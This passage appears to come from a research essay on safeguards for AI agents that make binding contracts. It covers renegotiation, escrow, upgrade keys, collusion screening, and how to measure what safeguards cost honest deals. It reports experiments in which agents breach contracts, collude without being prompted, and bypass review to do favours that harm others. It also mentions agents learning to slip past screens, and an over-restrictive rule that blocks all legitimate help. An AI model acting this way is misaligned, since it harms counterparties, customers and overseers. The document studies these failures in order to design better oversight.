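*Breaking the Secret* addresses this by hiding who made the report. The reporter signs with a *ring signature*, which proves that a member of a group signed without revealing which one, and collects the reward at a new address. That helps in a large group, but in a cartel of two, the firm that didn't report knows that the other did. A larger cartel could deter reporting without knowing who reported, by making every member forfeit its deposit if the operator punishes any of them. The operator should refuse to enforce such contracts, though it can't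 stop members from enforcing them on a public blockchain.

Rewards also attract false accusations. In the proposed scheme, a reporter has to put up a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the report fails. Suppose it falsely accuses $m$ honest firms and the operator believes it with probability $v$. It gains $mD$ if it succeeds and loses $D$ if it fails, so lying pays when

$$v > \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

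Accusing one firm is profitable only if the chance of success is above 50%, but accusing four is profitable above 20%. The reporter's deposit should therefore increase with the number of firms the reporter accuses.

Two firms might also collude for ten weeks, gain 80 between them, and then have one report the other. The reported firm's deposit would go to the reporter, and the two could split it afterwards. The scheme in *Breaking the Secret* prevents this by paying nothing for a report that arrives after the damage, but then the members of an old cartel have no reason to come forward. A better rule would offer leniency at any time, reward only early reports, and always make the reporter hand back what it gained.

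Getting evidence that can be checked may be the hardest part. Idowu and colleagues warn that an AI agent might offer only a summary or a probability, so an operator should ask for signed messages or log entries. Agents that drifted into collusion without an agreement will have neither, and a reward may not persuade agents that collude out of habit, like the pairs in Cahyono's experiment that continued after their incentive was gone. A firm's employees may be better witnesses. Idowu and colleagues cite American experience suggesting that paying whistleblowers a share of the fines brings in many more good tips.

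Idowu and colleagues describe a rule by Banerjee for sellers who have no agreement to report. It rewards a price cut instead of a confession. The platform promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. If the sellers believe the promise, each wants to cut first, and the platform never has to pay. But the platform must be able to tell punishment from ordinary competition, which Tran and Yu's test is meant to do.

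## Keeping commitments renegotiable

An honest contract can go wrong without anyone colluding. A flood may close the depot, or B may lose the customers it needed the depot to serve. If nobody can change the contract, the escrow service will keep collecting penalties for missed upkeep that would no longer help anyone. But every way out of a commitment gives the other side a reason to rely on it less.

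### Four powers to change or end a commitment

People use "renegotiation" loosely for several powers, which belong to different people:

| Power | Who holds it | Whom it protects | How the holder could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change by agreement | All the parties together | The parties, when circumstances change | Adding harmful terms after screening |
| Exit for a fee | One party | That party, when the other refuses a change | Leaving just when a breach would pay |
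| Revocation | A principal | The principal, against its own agent | Disowning a deal it has come to regret |
| Suspension | The operator or a regulator | Outsiders, and principals whose agents cheated them | Favouring one party, perhaps for a bribe |

A and B could get an honest depot contract through the screen in March and add a price floor in April. The operator should therefore screen each amendment as a new commitment and, if it goes beyond the agents' mandates, require new approval from the principals. The original contract can allow for routine changes, such as moving a payment date by a few days.

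When A revokes its agent's mandate, the agent can't sign anything more, but contracts it already signed within the mandate should stand. Otherwise A could revoke the mandate in any week when skipping its upkeep payment would save money. The law of agency takes a similar approach, and it may also protect a counterparty that hasn't heard about the revocation. An operator can reduce disputes over contracts signed after a revocation by keeping a list of revoked mandates that agents must check before they sign.

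None of these powers reverses what has already happened. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", tools that void or undo an agent's actions. They point out that rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them, but they treat when to undo a decision as a separate question. An escrow service can return a deposit it still holds but can't recover the money that A has already paid a roofer.

### Why parties forgive a breach

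Suppose A and B have no escrow and rely on a threat that if either firm breaks the agreement, both will break it in every later week. B breaks it once. Each firm can now expect 6 a week, but each would get 10 if both returned to the agreement. B suggests starting again. A gains 4 a week by accepting, so it probably will. If B foresaw this, the threat never gave it a reason to keep the agreement.

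This is as much a problem for the depot as for the price floor. B can skip an upkeep payment, apologise, and count on A wanting to keep the depot open.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) identifies which agreements between two players survive renegotiation. An agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no situation it can lead to is worse for both players than another situation it can lead to. The threat of permanent departure fails this test, because after a breach both firms would rather return to 10.

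A punishment passes the test if the innocent party gains from it. For example, B could be punished by having to keep the agreement for one week while A departs from it. A gets 12 that week and B gets 2, so B would like to skip the punishment but A wouldn't.

B also has to be willing to go through with it. If B refuses and departs as well, it gets 6 this week instead of 2, but it then has to do the penance next week and gets 2 instead of 10. With a chance $\delta$ of another week, B accepts the penance if

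$$8\delta \ge 4, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A chance of only one third was enough for the threat of permanent departure to work. Renegotiation therefore makes this kind of cooperation harder to sustain, but patient firms can still manage it.

Farrell and Maskin generalise the idea. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be what the players earn under the agreement, $g_A$ what A earns while punishing B, and $c_B$ the most B could earn in a round by resisting the punishment. Patient players can sustain the agreement if

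$$c_B < v_B \quad\text{and}\quad g_A \ge v_A,$$

and if a similar punishment exists for A. Here $c_B$ is 6 and $g_A$ is 12, while both firms earn 10 under the agreement. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and corrected it with slightly more demanding conditions. The depot example doesn't depend on the theorem, because the calculation above checks B's choices directly.

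*Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost every finite two-player game, when repeated by sufficiently patient players, has a renegotiation-proof agreement that wastes none of the possible gains.

Forgiveness is less of a problem if escrow pays the penalty to the injured party. If B breaks the agreement and owes A 5, A loses 5 by waiving the penalty. If the contract instead destroys B's deposit of 5, B can offer A 1 to agree to cancel the penalty, and A has a reason to accept because it would otherwise get nothing. B then ends up with 11, more than the 10 it would have earned by keeping the agreement. Penalties for breach should therefore go to the injured party, but the parties should have no power to waive fines for collusion.

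An AI agent might also be able to make itself unwilling to forgive. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that run in sealed hardware and can commit to forgetting information. In one example, a seller asks $10,000 for a rug, and a buyer keeps offering $4,000 while forgetting how long they have been haggling. The seller sees that waiting won't wear the buyer down and accepts the offer. An agent that discarded every apology for a breach might be just as hard to persuade. That would protect an honest agreement but also make a cartel's threats more credible.

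### Does easy renegotiation break up cartels?

If cartels forgive cheats when they can talk, laws against talking might help the cartels. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, makes this argument about the Sherman Act, the American law that prohibits firms from meeting to discuss prices. A law that makes meetings somewhat costly can benefit firms by helping them prevent renegotiation. McCutcheon suggests this could also explain why the legislature chose small sanctions.

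Suppose firms A and B agree to punish a price cut with a one-week price war, which costs each firm 4. If meetings are free, they will meet to call off the war. If a meeting carries an expected fine of 5 for each firm, they will let the war run. They might still risk that fine to set up the cartel, because a price floor lasting 26 weeks is worth 104 to each firm. Any expected fine between 4 and 104 would make the threat of a price war more credible without stopping the first meeting. An expected fine above 104 would prevent the cartel.

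The argument matters most when firms can't use a penance. In the running example they can, but only because B has no way to undercut A's low price. Farrell and Maskin also study two firms that sell identical goods and can set any price. A has to earn at least its usual profit while punishing B, but B can then undercut A slightly and take that profit. No collusion survives renegotiation unless the firms randomise their prices during the punishment. Randomising prevents B from knowing which price to undercut, so the firms can share a full monopoly profit as long as each gets at least about 32% of it. When the firms compete by choosing quantities instead, each needs just over a ninth.

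These results are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. According to Andersson and Wengström's *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (2007), renegotiation doesn't rule out any relevant collusive outcome if prices can move only in steps. In *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games* (2010), they found that even a tiny cost of renegotiating lets sufficiently patient firms sustain any collusive profit, whereas McCutcheon had concluded that the cost needed to be substantial. In practice, prices move in steps and renegotiating has some cost, so a regulator shouldn't expect easy renegotiation to break up a cartel.

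Laboratory experiments don't settle the question either. In *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion?* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007), pairs of sellers could exchange messages for free, at a low cost or at a high cost. When messages cost money, the sellers sent fewer of them, their agreements were more stable and their prices were higher. These results fit McCutcheon's prediction but didn't support her explanation for it.

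*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) found that free communication helped sellers collude. Subjects played a two-period pricing game in which a high price in the first period made sense only if cheating would bring a low price in the second. Without communication, prices soon fell to the competitive level. When subjects could chat before the game, collusion declined at first and later recovered.

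The researchers then let subjects chat between the two periods as well. Collusion was more common than in any other version, though in theory it should have ended because subjects could talk their way out of the punishment. They often tried to, and the financial punishments were weaker than in any other version with communication. But subjects also used the chat to tell off partners who had cheated them, which seems to have deterred cheating at almost no cost.

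Nobody knows whether AI agents would respond to a scolding in the same way. In Cahyono's experiment, the system, rather than a partner, sent a message naming the violation, and this sharply reduced collusion in only one of the three models.

Cartel members can also use the authorities to punish each other. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) found that fines without leniency led to fewer cartels but higher cartel prices, because subjects used the fines to punish one another. An operator that accepts complaints should therefore watch for firms that report a rival only after the rival cuts its prices.

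This debate is about cartels whose members must give up profits to punish one another. Under a price floor backed by escrow, the firm that kept its price high instead collects the penalty, so it has no reason to waive it. Letting the parties renegotiate freely would therefore do little to protect customers from such a contract.

### What it costs to leave

Exit is different because one party can use it without the other's consent. Suppose the contract still charges 5 for a breach, but B can pay A a fee to leave and is then free to depart. If both firms stay and keep the agreement, each gets 10. Otherwise, the result depends on whether A knows in time:

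| How B leaves | B gets | A gets | Does the contract hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly, for a fee of 1 | 11 | 3 | No |
| Secretly, for a fee of 3 | 9 | 5 | Only if each firm expects the other to stay |
| Secretly, for a fee of 5 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| With notice, for no fee | 6 | 6 | Yes |

When exit is secret, the fee effectively replaces the penalty, so the thresholds of 2 and 4 for a cap on transfers also apply to the fee. A contract with a penalty of 5 and a secret exit fee of 1 deters no better than a contract with a penalty of 1.

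Notice changes the result because once A knows that B is leaving, it also stops keeping the agreement, and both firms get 6. B was getting 10, so it has no reason to leave even if leaving is free. The notice has to arrive before A commits itself for the week. If A has already paid for this week's upkeep, B's exit works like a secret one until the next payment is due.

Notice alone doesn't protect a party that has invested in the project. In the earlier example of the depot's new roof, A pays for the work and B owes A 5 a week for six weeks. If B leaves after two weeks, it still owes A 20. If A can rent B's space to another haulier for 3 a week, A loses only 2 a week for the remaining four weeks, so a fee of 8 would compensate A and let B leave for less than the 20 it owed.

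In automated negotiation, a contract that a party can leave by paying a fee is called a *leveled commitment contract*, a term from work by Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser. Each party to such a contract may wait for the other to leave first. If the depot becomes useless to both firms, each would rather collect the fee than pay it, and both may stay too long. They can avoid this by agreeing to end the contract without a fee.

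Exit rules affect the depot and the price floor alike, because the two contracts have the same payoffs. Members of the price floor could leave with notice at any time, but they would stay for the same reason honest partners would. Protecting customers therefore depends on someone other than the parties being able to suspend the contract without their consent.

The parties should have no way to contract around that power. A cartel might raise its penalty to make up for the risk that the operator will freeze the contract and never release the money. If its members expect only a 20% chance that the money will be released, the penalty would have to exceed 20 for its expected value to exceed 4. A cap on transfers would prevent this.

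### What courts will enforce

Contract law limits how harshly a contract can punish a breach. American courts generally enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. In England, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015) that a clause is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. French judges can reduce a clearly excessive sum.

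If B departs alone, A gets 2 instead of 10, a loss of 8. A transfer of 5 is less than that loss, but a transfer of 80 would be much harder to defend. A smart contract would transfer the 80 anyway, and B would have to sue to get it back. The operator should compare each penalty with the likely loss before accepting a contract.

Courts are also reluctant to let parties ban all future changes. Many contracts say that they can be amended only in writing. American judges have traditionally allowed oral changes anyway, reasoning that parties who can agree to a rule can also agree to drop it. English law is stricter. In *Rock Advertising v MWB Business Exchange* (2018), the UK Supreme Court refused to recognise an oral change to a contract with such a clause, though the parties could still have changed it in writing.

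The parties to a smart contract can often undo its effects even if they have no way to amend it. For example, if the code makes B pay A 5, A can send the money back.

Courts are more suspicious of changes that one side extracts by a threat. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen who had sailed to Alaska for an agreed wage refused to work without a raise. Their employer couldn't replace them in time, so its local manager agreed. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the raise.

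Once A has paid for the roof, B could try something similar by refusing to contribute unless A cuts the weekly payment from 5 to 3. A's agent might accept to avoid a long dispute. B can't withhold its contribution if all 30 is already in escrow. For other contracts, the operator could require the principal's approval for any amendment that helps only one side.

### Pauses, upgrades and expiry dates

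Code on a blockchain normally can't change once published. Developers get around this by splitting a smart contract into two programs. A permanent program holds the money and the records and looks up the current rules in the other program. Whoever holds the *upgrade key* can point the permanent program to new rules. A *pause* function stops certain actions, such as payouts, and an *expiry date* lets the parties recover their deposits after that date without anyone's permission.

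The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, similarly required smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to be stopped or interrupted.

An upgrade key creates a new danger, because its holder could write rules that send every deposit to itself. Even a key that can only pause penalties is worth money. B could bribe the keyholder to switch off penalties for a week, then depart and gain an extra $2,000 while A loses $8,000. Someone with the key to 1,000 such contracts could sell pauses worth up to $2 million a week.

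Schlegel and Sun make the general point that the people who run a market may act strategically too. They cite work by Akbarpour and Li showing that many standard auction designs fail if the auctioneer can exploit what it knows. The operator can limit the abuse of keys in several ways:

- **Split the keys.** If any change needs three of five keyholders, and the five work for different organisations, B has to bribe three of them.
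- **Keep recording debts during a pause.** As with a freeze during an investigation, B would still owe the penalty afterwards.
- **End pauses automatically.** A pause might lapse after seven days unless an independent reviewer extends it.
- **Announce upgrades in advance.** The parties can then leave under the old rules if they don't like the new ones.

Announcing an upgrade could also prompt a cartel to withdraw its deposits before the new rules take effect. When the operator suspects collusion, it should pause the contract before announcing the upgrade.

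Having no key can be just as dangerous. In November 2017, a user accidentally took control of a program that hundreds of digital wallets from the company Parity relied on, and then destroyed it. More than 500,000 ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, became inaccessible, and nobody had a key that could restore the program.

### When agents sign bad contracts or break good ones

How much flexibility agents need depends partly on how well they plan ahead. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tested this with ContractSim, a game in which a customer hires a caterer to supply pizza, pasta and soup. The two agents negotiate for up to 50 rounds, then alternate between payments and deliveries for 11 weeks. In the most uncertain versions, ingredient prices change, stock spoils, and as little as half an order may arrive. The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and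 GPT-5.6 Sol in all nine combinations.

The agents agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. Without uncertainty, their contracts were fairly efficient. In one of the two most uncertain versions, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that left both sides better off on average, compared with seven in the other. Unless the researchers prompted them, the agents did not add contingency clauses, such as a right to substitute one dish for another or make up a missed delivery later. Prompting led to more of these clauses but barely made the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil.

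The researchers tested compliance separately, using 180 contracts they had prepared themselves. With a partner that would comply as long as they did, the agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. Gemini had the lowest rate, as a supplier. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, as a customer, and typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the food.

Breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompt prohibited it or gave the agents institutional incentives to comply, such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. The agents also earned less. With both changes in place, the suppliers did much worse than a program that complied rationally.

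These results don't show whether agents need stricter contracts or more forgiving ones, because the agents couldn't renegotiate after signing. They do show that the agents weren't breaking contracts just because the terms were too hard. In the uncertain versions, agents broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as when they had a 55% chance. Adding contingency clauses didn't help either. Looser terms are therefore no substitute for enforcement, and holding the final payment in escrow would stop GPT-5.6 Sol's usual form of breach.

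Strict enforcement has drawbacks, though. About 15% of the agents' deals left a party worse off than no deal, and enforcing those to the letter would hold a principal to its agent's mistake. Some breaches may also be a sign that the parties could agree on better terms. One Claude Opus 5 supplier made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped.

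In one of the most uncertain versions, a pizza is worth $12 to the customer, and its ingredients cost between $4 and $8 if everything arrives. If the contract price is $7 and the ingredients cost $8 this week, the supplier loses $1 on each pizza and would rather stop. Raising the price to $9 would give the supplier a $1 profit and still leave the customer $3 better off. If half the ingredients go missing, a pizza could cost $16 to make, which is more than it is worth to the customer, so both sides could do better by cancelling the delivery and agreeing on compensation.

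But only the supplier knows its costs, so it could also ask for $9 in a week when the ingredients cost $4. The operator could make this harder by offering a template that ties the price to a published index of ingredient costs. The parties would then need to renegotiate only for events the index didn't cover, such as a lost shipment, and the supplier could be asked to prove the loss with a delivery record.

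## Measuring what the safeguards cost legitimate cooperation

Every safeguard that stops bad deals also hinders some honest ones. To judge whether a safeguard is worth that loss, an operator first needs to know how much agents gain from being able to commit. The best evidence comes from CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues.

They tested six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. The models played every possible match-up three times in four games:

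- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount from $2 to $5. Both get the lower amount, but the player who named it gains $2 and the other loses $2.

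The researchers scaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The game columns below show their results for each game, converted to that scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Traveler's dilemma | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
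| Reputation, showing a partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, also showing past partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, the agents missed out on almost everything they could have gained. Contracts recovered the most on average, although repetition did better in the trust game. The gains from contracts varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

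The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the better earners grow over 1,000 steps. The researchers couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because partners change every round under that mechanism. Selection improved the results for repetition the most. Once the weaker models had mostly disappeared, repetition worked almost as well as contracts.

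An operator that refused all binding contracts might therefore lose little in a market where capable agents deal with the same partners for years. It would lose much more among strangers, where agents can rely only on reputation. Newcomers also keep entering real markets, so these markets may never reach the selected population.

These scores include the traveler's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as a game between two sellers setting prices. "Cooperation" in that game means a high price, which customers would have to pay. Without it, contracts average 0.83 and repetition 0.66. Selection also raised repetition's score in the pricing game to the maximum of 1.00, so refusing to enforce contracts would do little to protect customers from well-chosen agents that meet repeatedly.

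Nobody has a good estimate of what agents' commitments are worth in real markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. People would then attempt deals that used to be more trouble than they were worth. Shahidi and colleagues do not estimate the gains, and they call the net effect on welfare an empirical question, partly because making deals easier also causes congestion. For example, AI-written job applications can flood employers and make it harder to find the right candidate.

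These newly possible deals are also the easiest for a safeguard to prevent. A deal worth $60 to the two sides together isn't worthwhile if negotiating it takes $200 of people's time. It becomes worthwhile if an agent can negotiate it for $1, but a $100 review would make it unprofitable again.

### Where the costs arise

An operator should measure six costs separately, because each has different causes.

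| Cost | Safeguards that mainly cause it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Deals refused | Limits on permitted contracts, screening | Have a second reviewer examine a sample of refusals and estimate what the honest ones were worth |
| Deals delayed | Principal approval, human review | Multiply the waiting time by the deal's weekly value |
| Deals never proposed | Screening, sanctions, large deposits | Introduce a safeguard in some markets first and compare the number of proposals |
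| Weaker commitment | Caps on transfers, freezes, pauses, easy exit | Compare how often parties keep agreements with and without the safeguard |
| Disclosure of secrets | Screening, logging | Record who sees which data, and ask firms what they would pay to keep the data private |
| Running costs | All five | Add up staff time, computing, storage and the cost of tying up deposits |

An operator that looks only at its own records will miss deals that nobody proposed. Idowu and colleagues warn that aggressive sanctions could make agents too cautious to cooperate even when cooperation is useful. A drop in refusals could therefore mean that honest firms have stopped applying.

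Running costs also depend on how agents respond. If a reward for reporting collusion attracts false accusations, checking them can overwhelm the system, as Idowu and colleagues point out. Agents could also flood reviewers with contracts, since submitting one is almost free. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to this kind of flood with charges or other limits. A small fee for each submission would protect the reviewers' time but discourage some small honest deals.

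### A budget for the screen

The screen for third-party harm in the earlier example receives 10,000 contracts and flags 585, of which 495 are harmless and 90 harmful. To put a value on its mistakes, we assume that every harmless contract is like the depot, which is worth $10,000 a week to everyone combined, and that every harmful contract is like the price floor, which costs customers $12,000 a week and brings the firms $8,000.

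If the operator refuses everything the screen flags, it loses 495 × 10 = 4,950 a week in honest gains. It saves customers 90 × 12 = 1,080, but the firms lose 720, so for society as a whole this offsets only 360 of the loss. Outsiders alone gain a net 90, because customers gain 1,080 but the other hauliers who would have used the depots lose 990.

The figure of 4,950 is probably too high, because most contracts are worth less than the depot. But refusing everything would break even only if the average harmless contract were worth about $730 a week. Some refused deals might also go ahead on trust. If the same share of depot and price-floor deals did so, both sides of the budget would shrink by the same proportion and the conclusion would not change.

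Human review helps a lot. As before, the reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful contracts and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. The table also shows the results if the operator screens only the 1,000 contracts between competitors, 80 of which are harmful.

| Policy | Weekly loss from honest deals refused | Weekly gain from harmful deals stopped | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything flagged | 4,950 | 360 | −4,590 |
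| Review everything flagged | 248 | 324 | +77 |
| Refuse flagged contracts between competitors | 460 | 288 | −172 |
| Review flagged contracts between competitors | 23 | 259 | +236 |

The last policy does best because harmful contracts are more common among competitors. In this example, reviews elsewhere do more harm than good. They stop 16 harmful contracts, which saves 65 a week, but they wrongly refuse 22 honest ones, which loses 225. Customers would still prefer those reviews, since the 16 harmful contracts would otherwise cost them 194 a week.

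If the rate of wrong refusals stays the same, reviewing every contract breaks even only if the reviewer catches at least 69% of the harmful ones, and a tired reviewer might catch fewer.

Delay could also cancel the benefit of review. Suppose contracts end on a fixed date 26 weeks away, so that waiting for a review shortens them. Reviewing every contract then has a net benefit only if reviews take less than about three days, because most of the delayed contracts are honest. If the operator reviews only contracts between competitors, reviews can take up to 15 weeks before the delay outweighs the benefit. An operator should therefore let flagged contracts between non-competitors start while it checks them, provided it can still undo them.

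A stricter policy makes sense in a market where a larger share of contracts is harmful. Refusing everything flagged is worthwhile once more than 12% of all submitted contracts are harmful, and reviewing everything is worthwhile above about 0.8%.

The budget so far leaves out deterrence. A screen may stop firms from submitting price floors, and each one deterred saves society 4 a week without needing a review. To justify refusing everything flagged, though, the screen would have to deter about 1,150 price floors, more than eleven times as many as the operator receives. It could also deter honest firms, and losing one depot contract cancels the benefit of deterring two and a half price floors.

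In all these sums, the firms' extra profit offsets part of the customers' loss. Under competition law, that offset doesn't excuse naked price-fixing. A price floor that cost customers 12 and brought the firms 13 would still be illegal, and an operator that enforced it would be helping the cartel. Once a reviewer establishes that a contract fixes prices and serves no joint project, the operator should refuse it whatever the total.

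The budget is useful when the operator is still unsure what a contract does. If the firms' profit counts, refusal is better on average when the chance of a price floor is above 71% (10/14). If only the customers' loss of 12 counts against the depot's 10, the threshold falls to 45% (10/22). Only 15% of flagged contracts are harmful, so a flag alone doesn't justify refusal under either standard.

### Testing the depot and the price floor together

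A budget needs measured error rates. An operator that tests its safeguards only against cartels won't learn how much legitimate cooperation they block. In the secret-tools experiment by Zeng and Rudzicz, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored equally on a test for collusion alone, since both refused every openly unfair offer. But when the researchers offered fair tools that every player could use, Qwen always accepted and Claude always refused.

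An operator should therefore run the same agents and safeguards through pairs of games. In one game the agents could gain from a depot contract, and in the other from a price floor. The two games should have the same payoffs for the parties and differ only in what the agents' actions do to outsiders. The test could work like this:

1. Run both games without binding contracts, with unrestricted contracts, and with contracts subject to the safeguards.
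2. Start fresh agents in each game. Cahyono found that even part of an agent's memory is often enough to carry collusion forward, so habits from one game could distort the next.
3. Vary the wording of contracts and instructions, and keep some versions hidden from whoever tunes the safeguards.
4. Record where each lost deal failed, for example because no agent proposed it or because the principal rejected it.
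5. Let the agents adapt to the safeguards, replace the ones that earn least, and run the test again.

The fifth step matters because selection can change the results as sharply as it did in CoopEval. Agents may also learn to avoid whatever triggers the screen.

The operator can then report two numbers. Let $G$ be the total gain to everyone in the cooperative game and $H$ the harm to customers in the collusive game. The subscript 0 means no contracts, 1 means unrestricted contracts, and $s$ means contracts with safeguards. The shares of gains kept, $K$, and harm prevented, $P$, are

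$$K = \frac{G_s - G_0}{G_1 - G_0}, \qquad P = \frac{H_1 - H_s}{H_1 - H_0}.$$

If the depot contracts still yield 9 of their 10 under the safeguards, $K$ is 0.9. If the harm from price floors falls from 12 to 3, $P$ is 0.75. If the sellers collude even without a contract, $H_1$ equals $H_0$ and $P$ is undefined.

Neither $K$ nor $P$ means much alone. An operator that refuses every contract gets a perfect $P$ of 1 but a $K$ of 0, and one that refuses a random half of contracts gets 0.5 for both. Any safeguard that treats the two games alike has $K + P = 1$, so a useful safeguard needs $K + P > 1$.

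That is a minimum standard. If only 1% of contracts are harmful, a safeguard with a $P$ of 0.9 has to keep more than 99.6% of honest gains to benefit society overall. If each honest deal either survives or fails completely, the operator would need about 825 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the safeguard meets this threshold.

### The closest existing experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run such a test with binding commitments. Wyse and colleagues tested contracts only where cooperation was welcome. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions, but only where cooperation was unwelcome, so the lower profits under sanctions don't show whether sanctions would also discourage useful joint projects.

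*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a general trade-off, the "multi-agent security tax", in which stronger controls reduce harmful behaviour but also make agents worse at working together. The phrase is the title of a 2025 paper by Peigné and colleagues about security and collaboration.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closest to a paired test, using FavorBench to measure help and harm together. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent can edit only its own files and has to ask a reviewer for any other change. After two tasks the reviewer becomes unavailable, but the agent that owns a file can still change it as a favour to the other, bypassing the review.

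In "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but a safe alternative always exists. Each trap has a matched version in which the absent team doesn't depend on the file. Agents get no reward for helping, but they did favours in 58.8% of runs across four models, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks harmed the absent team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with a rate of at most 1.4%.

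Choudhury and colleagues then tried several safeguards on GPT-6-Luna. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours, but it also cut the success rate of agents who needed help from 86% to 0%. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer cut that rate to 61%, and the remaining favours on trap tasks were as likely to do harm as before. The reviewer rule kept about 71% of the gains and, if favours fell by the same proportion on trap tasks, prevented about 29% of the harm, which is no better than refusing 29% of favours at random.

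Other safeguards did better in runs with only trap tasks. The last column is the rate of favours multiplied by the share of favours that did harm.

| Safeguard | Agents who needed help succeeded | Favours that did harm | All tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| After a failure, a list of recently edited files | 83.0% | 25.5% | 21% |
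| After a failure, the exact code that caused it | 83.5% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty and the exact feedback prevented about half the harm, but only the penalty reduced useful help. With feedback, the agents learned to make the change safely. An operator could do something similar by telling an honest firm which clause affects outsiders and suggesting a harmless replacement.

This would work less well on a cartel. The helpers in FavorBench gained nothing from the damage they caused, whereas agents that agree on a price floor profit from the high prices and already know who pays those prices. They would also learn from detailed feedback how to get past the screen. The experiment also had no contracts and tested the safeguards on only one model.

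Choudhury and colleagues also propose a rule, which they didn't test, that lets an agent help outside its own task if a check shows that nobody else will be worse off. They prove that the rule prevents harm to others if the check never approves a harmful action and if reviewed changes and an agent's edits for its own task are also safe. A check that rejected every action would never approve a harmful one, so a safety proof of this kind has to come with a measurement of how many harmless actions the check lets through.

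*Colosseum* (2026) offers another way to score the collusive game. It gives a group of agents a shared objective and calculates their regret, which is how far their actions fall short of the best result for that objective. A language model separately checks their conversations for signs of collusion. Using both measures would help an operator tell agents that only talk about colluding from agents that collude without saying so. Across nineteen models, *Colosseum* found unprompted collusion in both actions and conversations.

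### Safeguards alone and in combination

Scores for individual safeguards can mislead, because some safeguards work only together. The depot and the price floor show this even without an experiment. In the table, the firms care about only one week, and the proxy is poor, with a reliability $p-f$ of 0.3.

| Safeguard | Depot gains kept | Price-floor harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers capped at 2 | 0 | 1 |
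| Transfers capped at 5 | 1 | 0 |
| No payments that depend on customer prices | 1 | 0 |
| The last two together | 1 | 1 |
| Principal approval | 1 | 0 |

The earlier calculation showed that the cap of 5 and the ban on price terms stop the price floor only when used together, so an operator that tested each rule separately would have discarded both.

A general cap on transfers protects outsiders as well as principals, so it is still needed when mandates limit how much a principal can lose. Members of a cartel would willingly sign mandates for large penalties, so an operator that removed the cap as redundant would let them enforce their price floor again. Only the collusive half of a paired test would reveal the mistake.

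Some safeguards reduce the burden that others place on legitimate cooperation. If 8,000 of the 10,000 contracts use templates that rule out harm to outsiders, the operator can exempt them from screening. False alarms then fall from 495 to 95, and the net benefit of reviewing every flagged contract rises from 77 to 277 a week. Good logs also help, because the operator can let a doubtful contract start and check later what it did.

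Safeguards can also undermine each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may make it harder for agents to report collusion. Some system designs scatter the evidence that monitors need, so monitoring takes more resources.

Adding more safeguards also gets expensive when every contract has to pass all of them. Suppose each of five independent safeguards keeps 98% of honest deals and catches half of the harmful ones. Together they catch 97% of the harmful deals but keep only 90% of the honest ones:

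$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97, \qquad 0.98^5 \approx 0.90.$$

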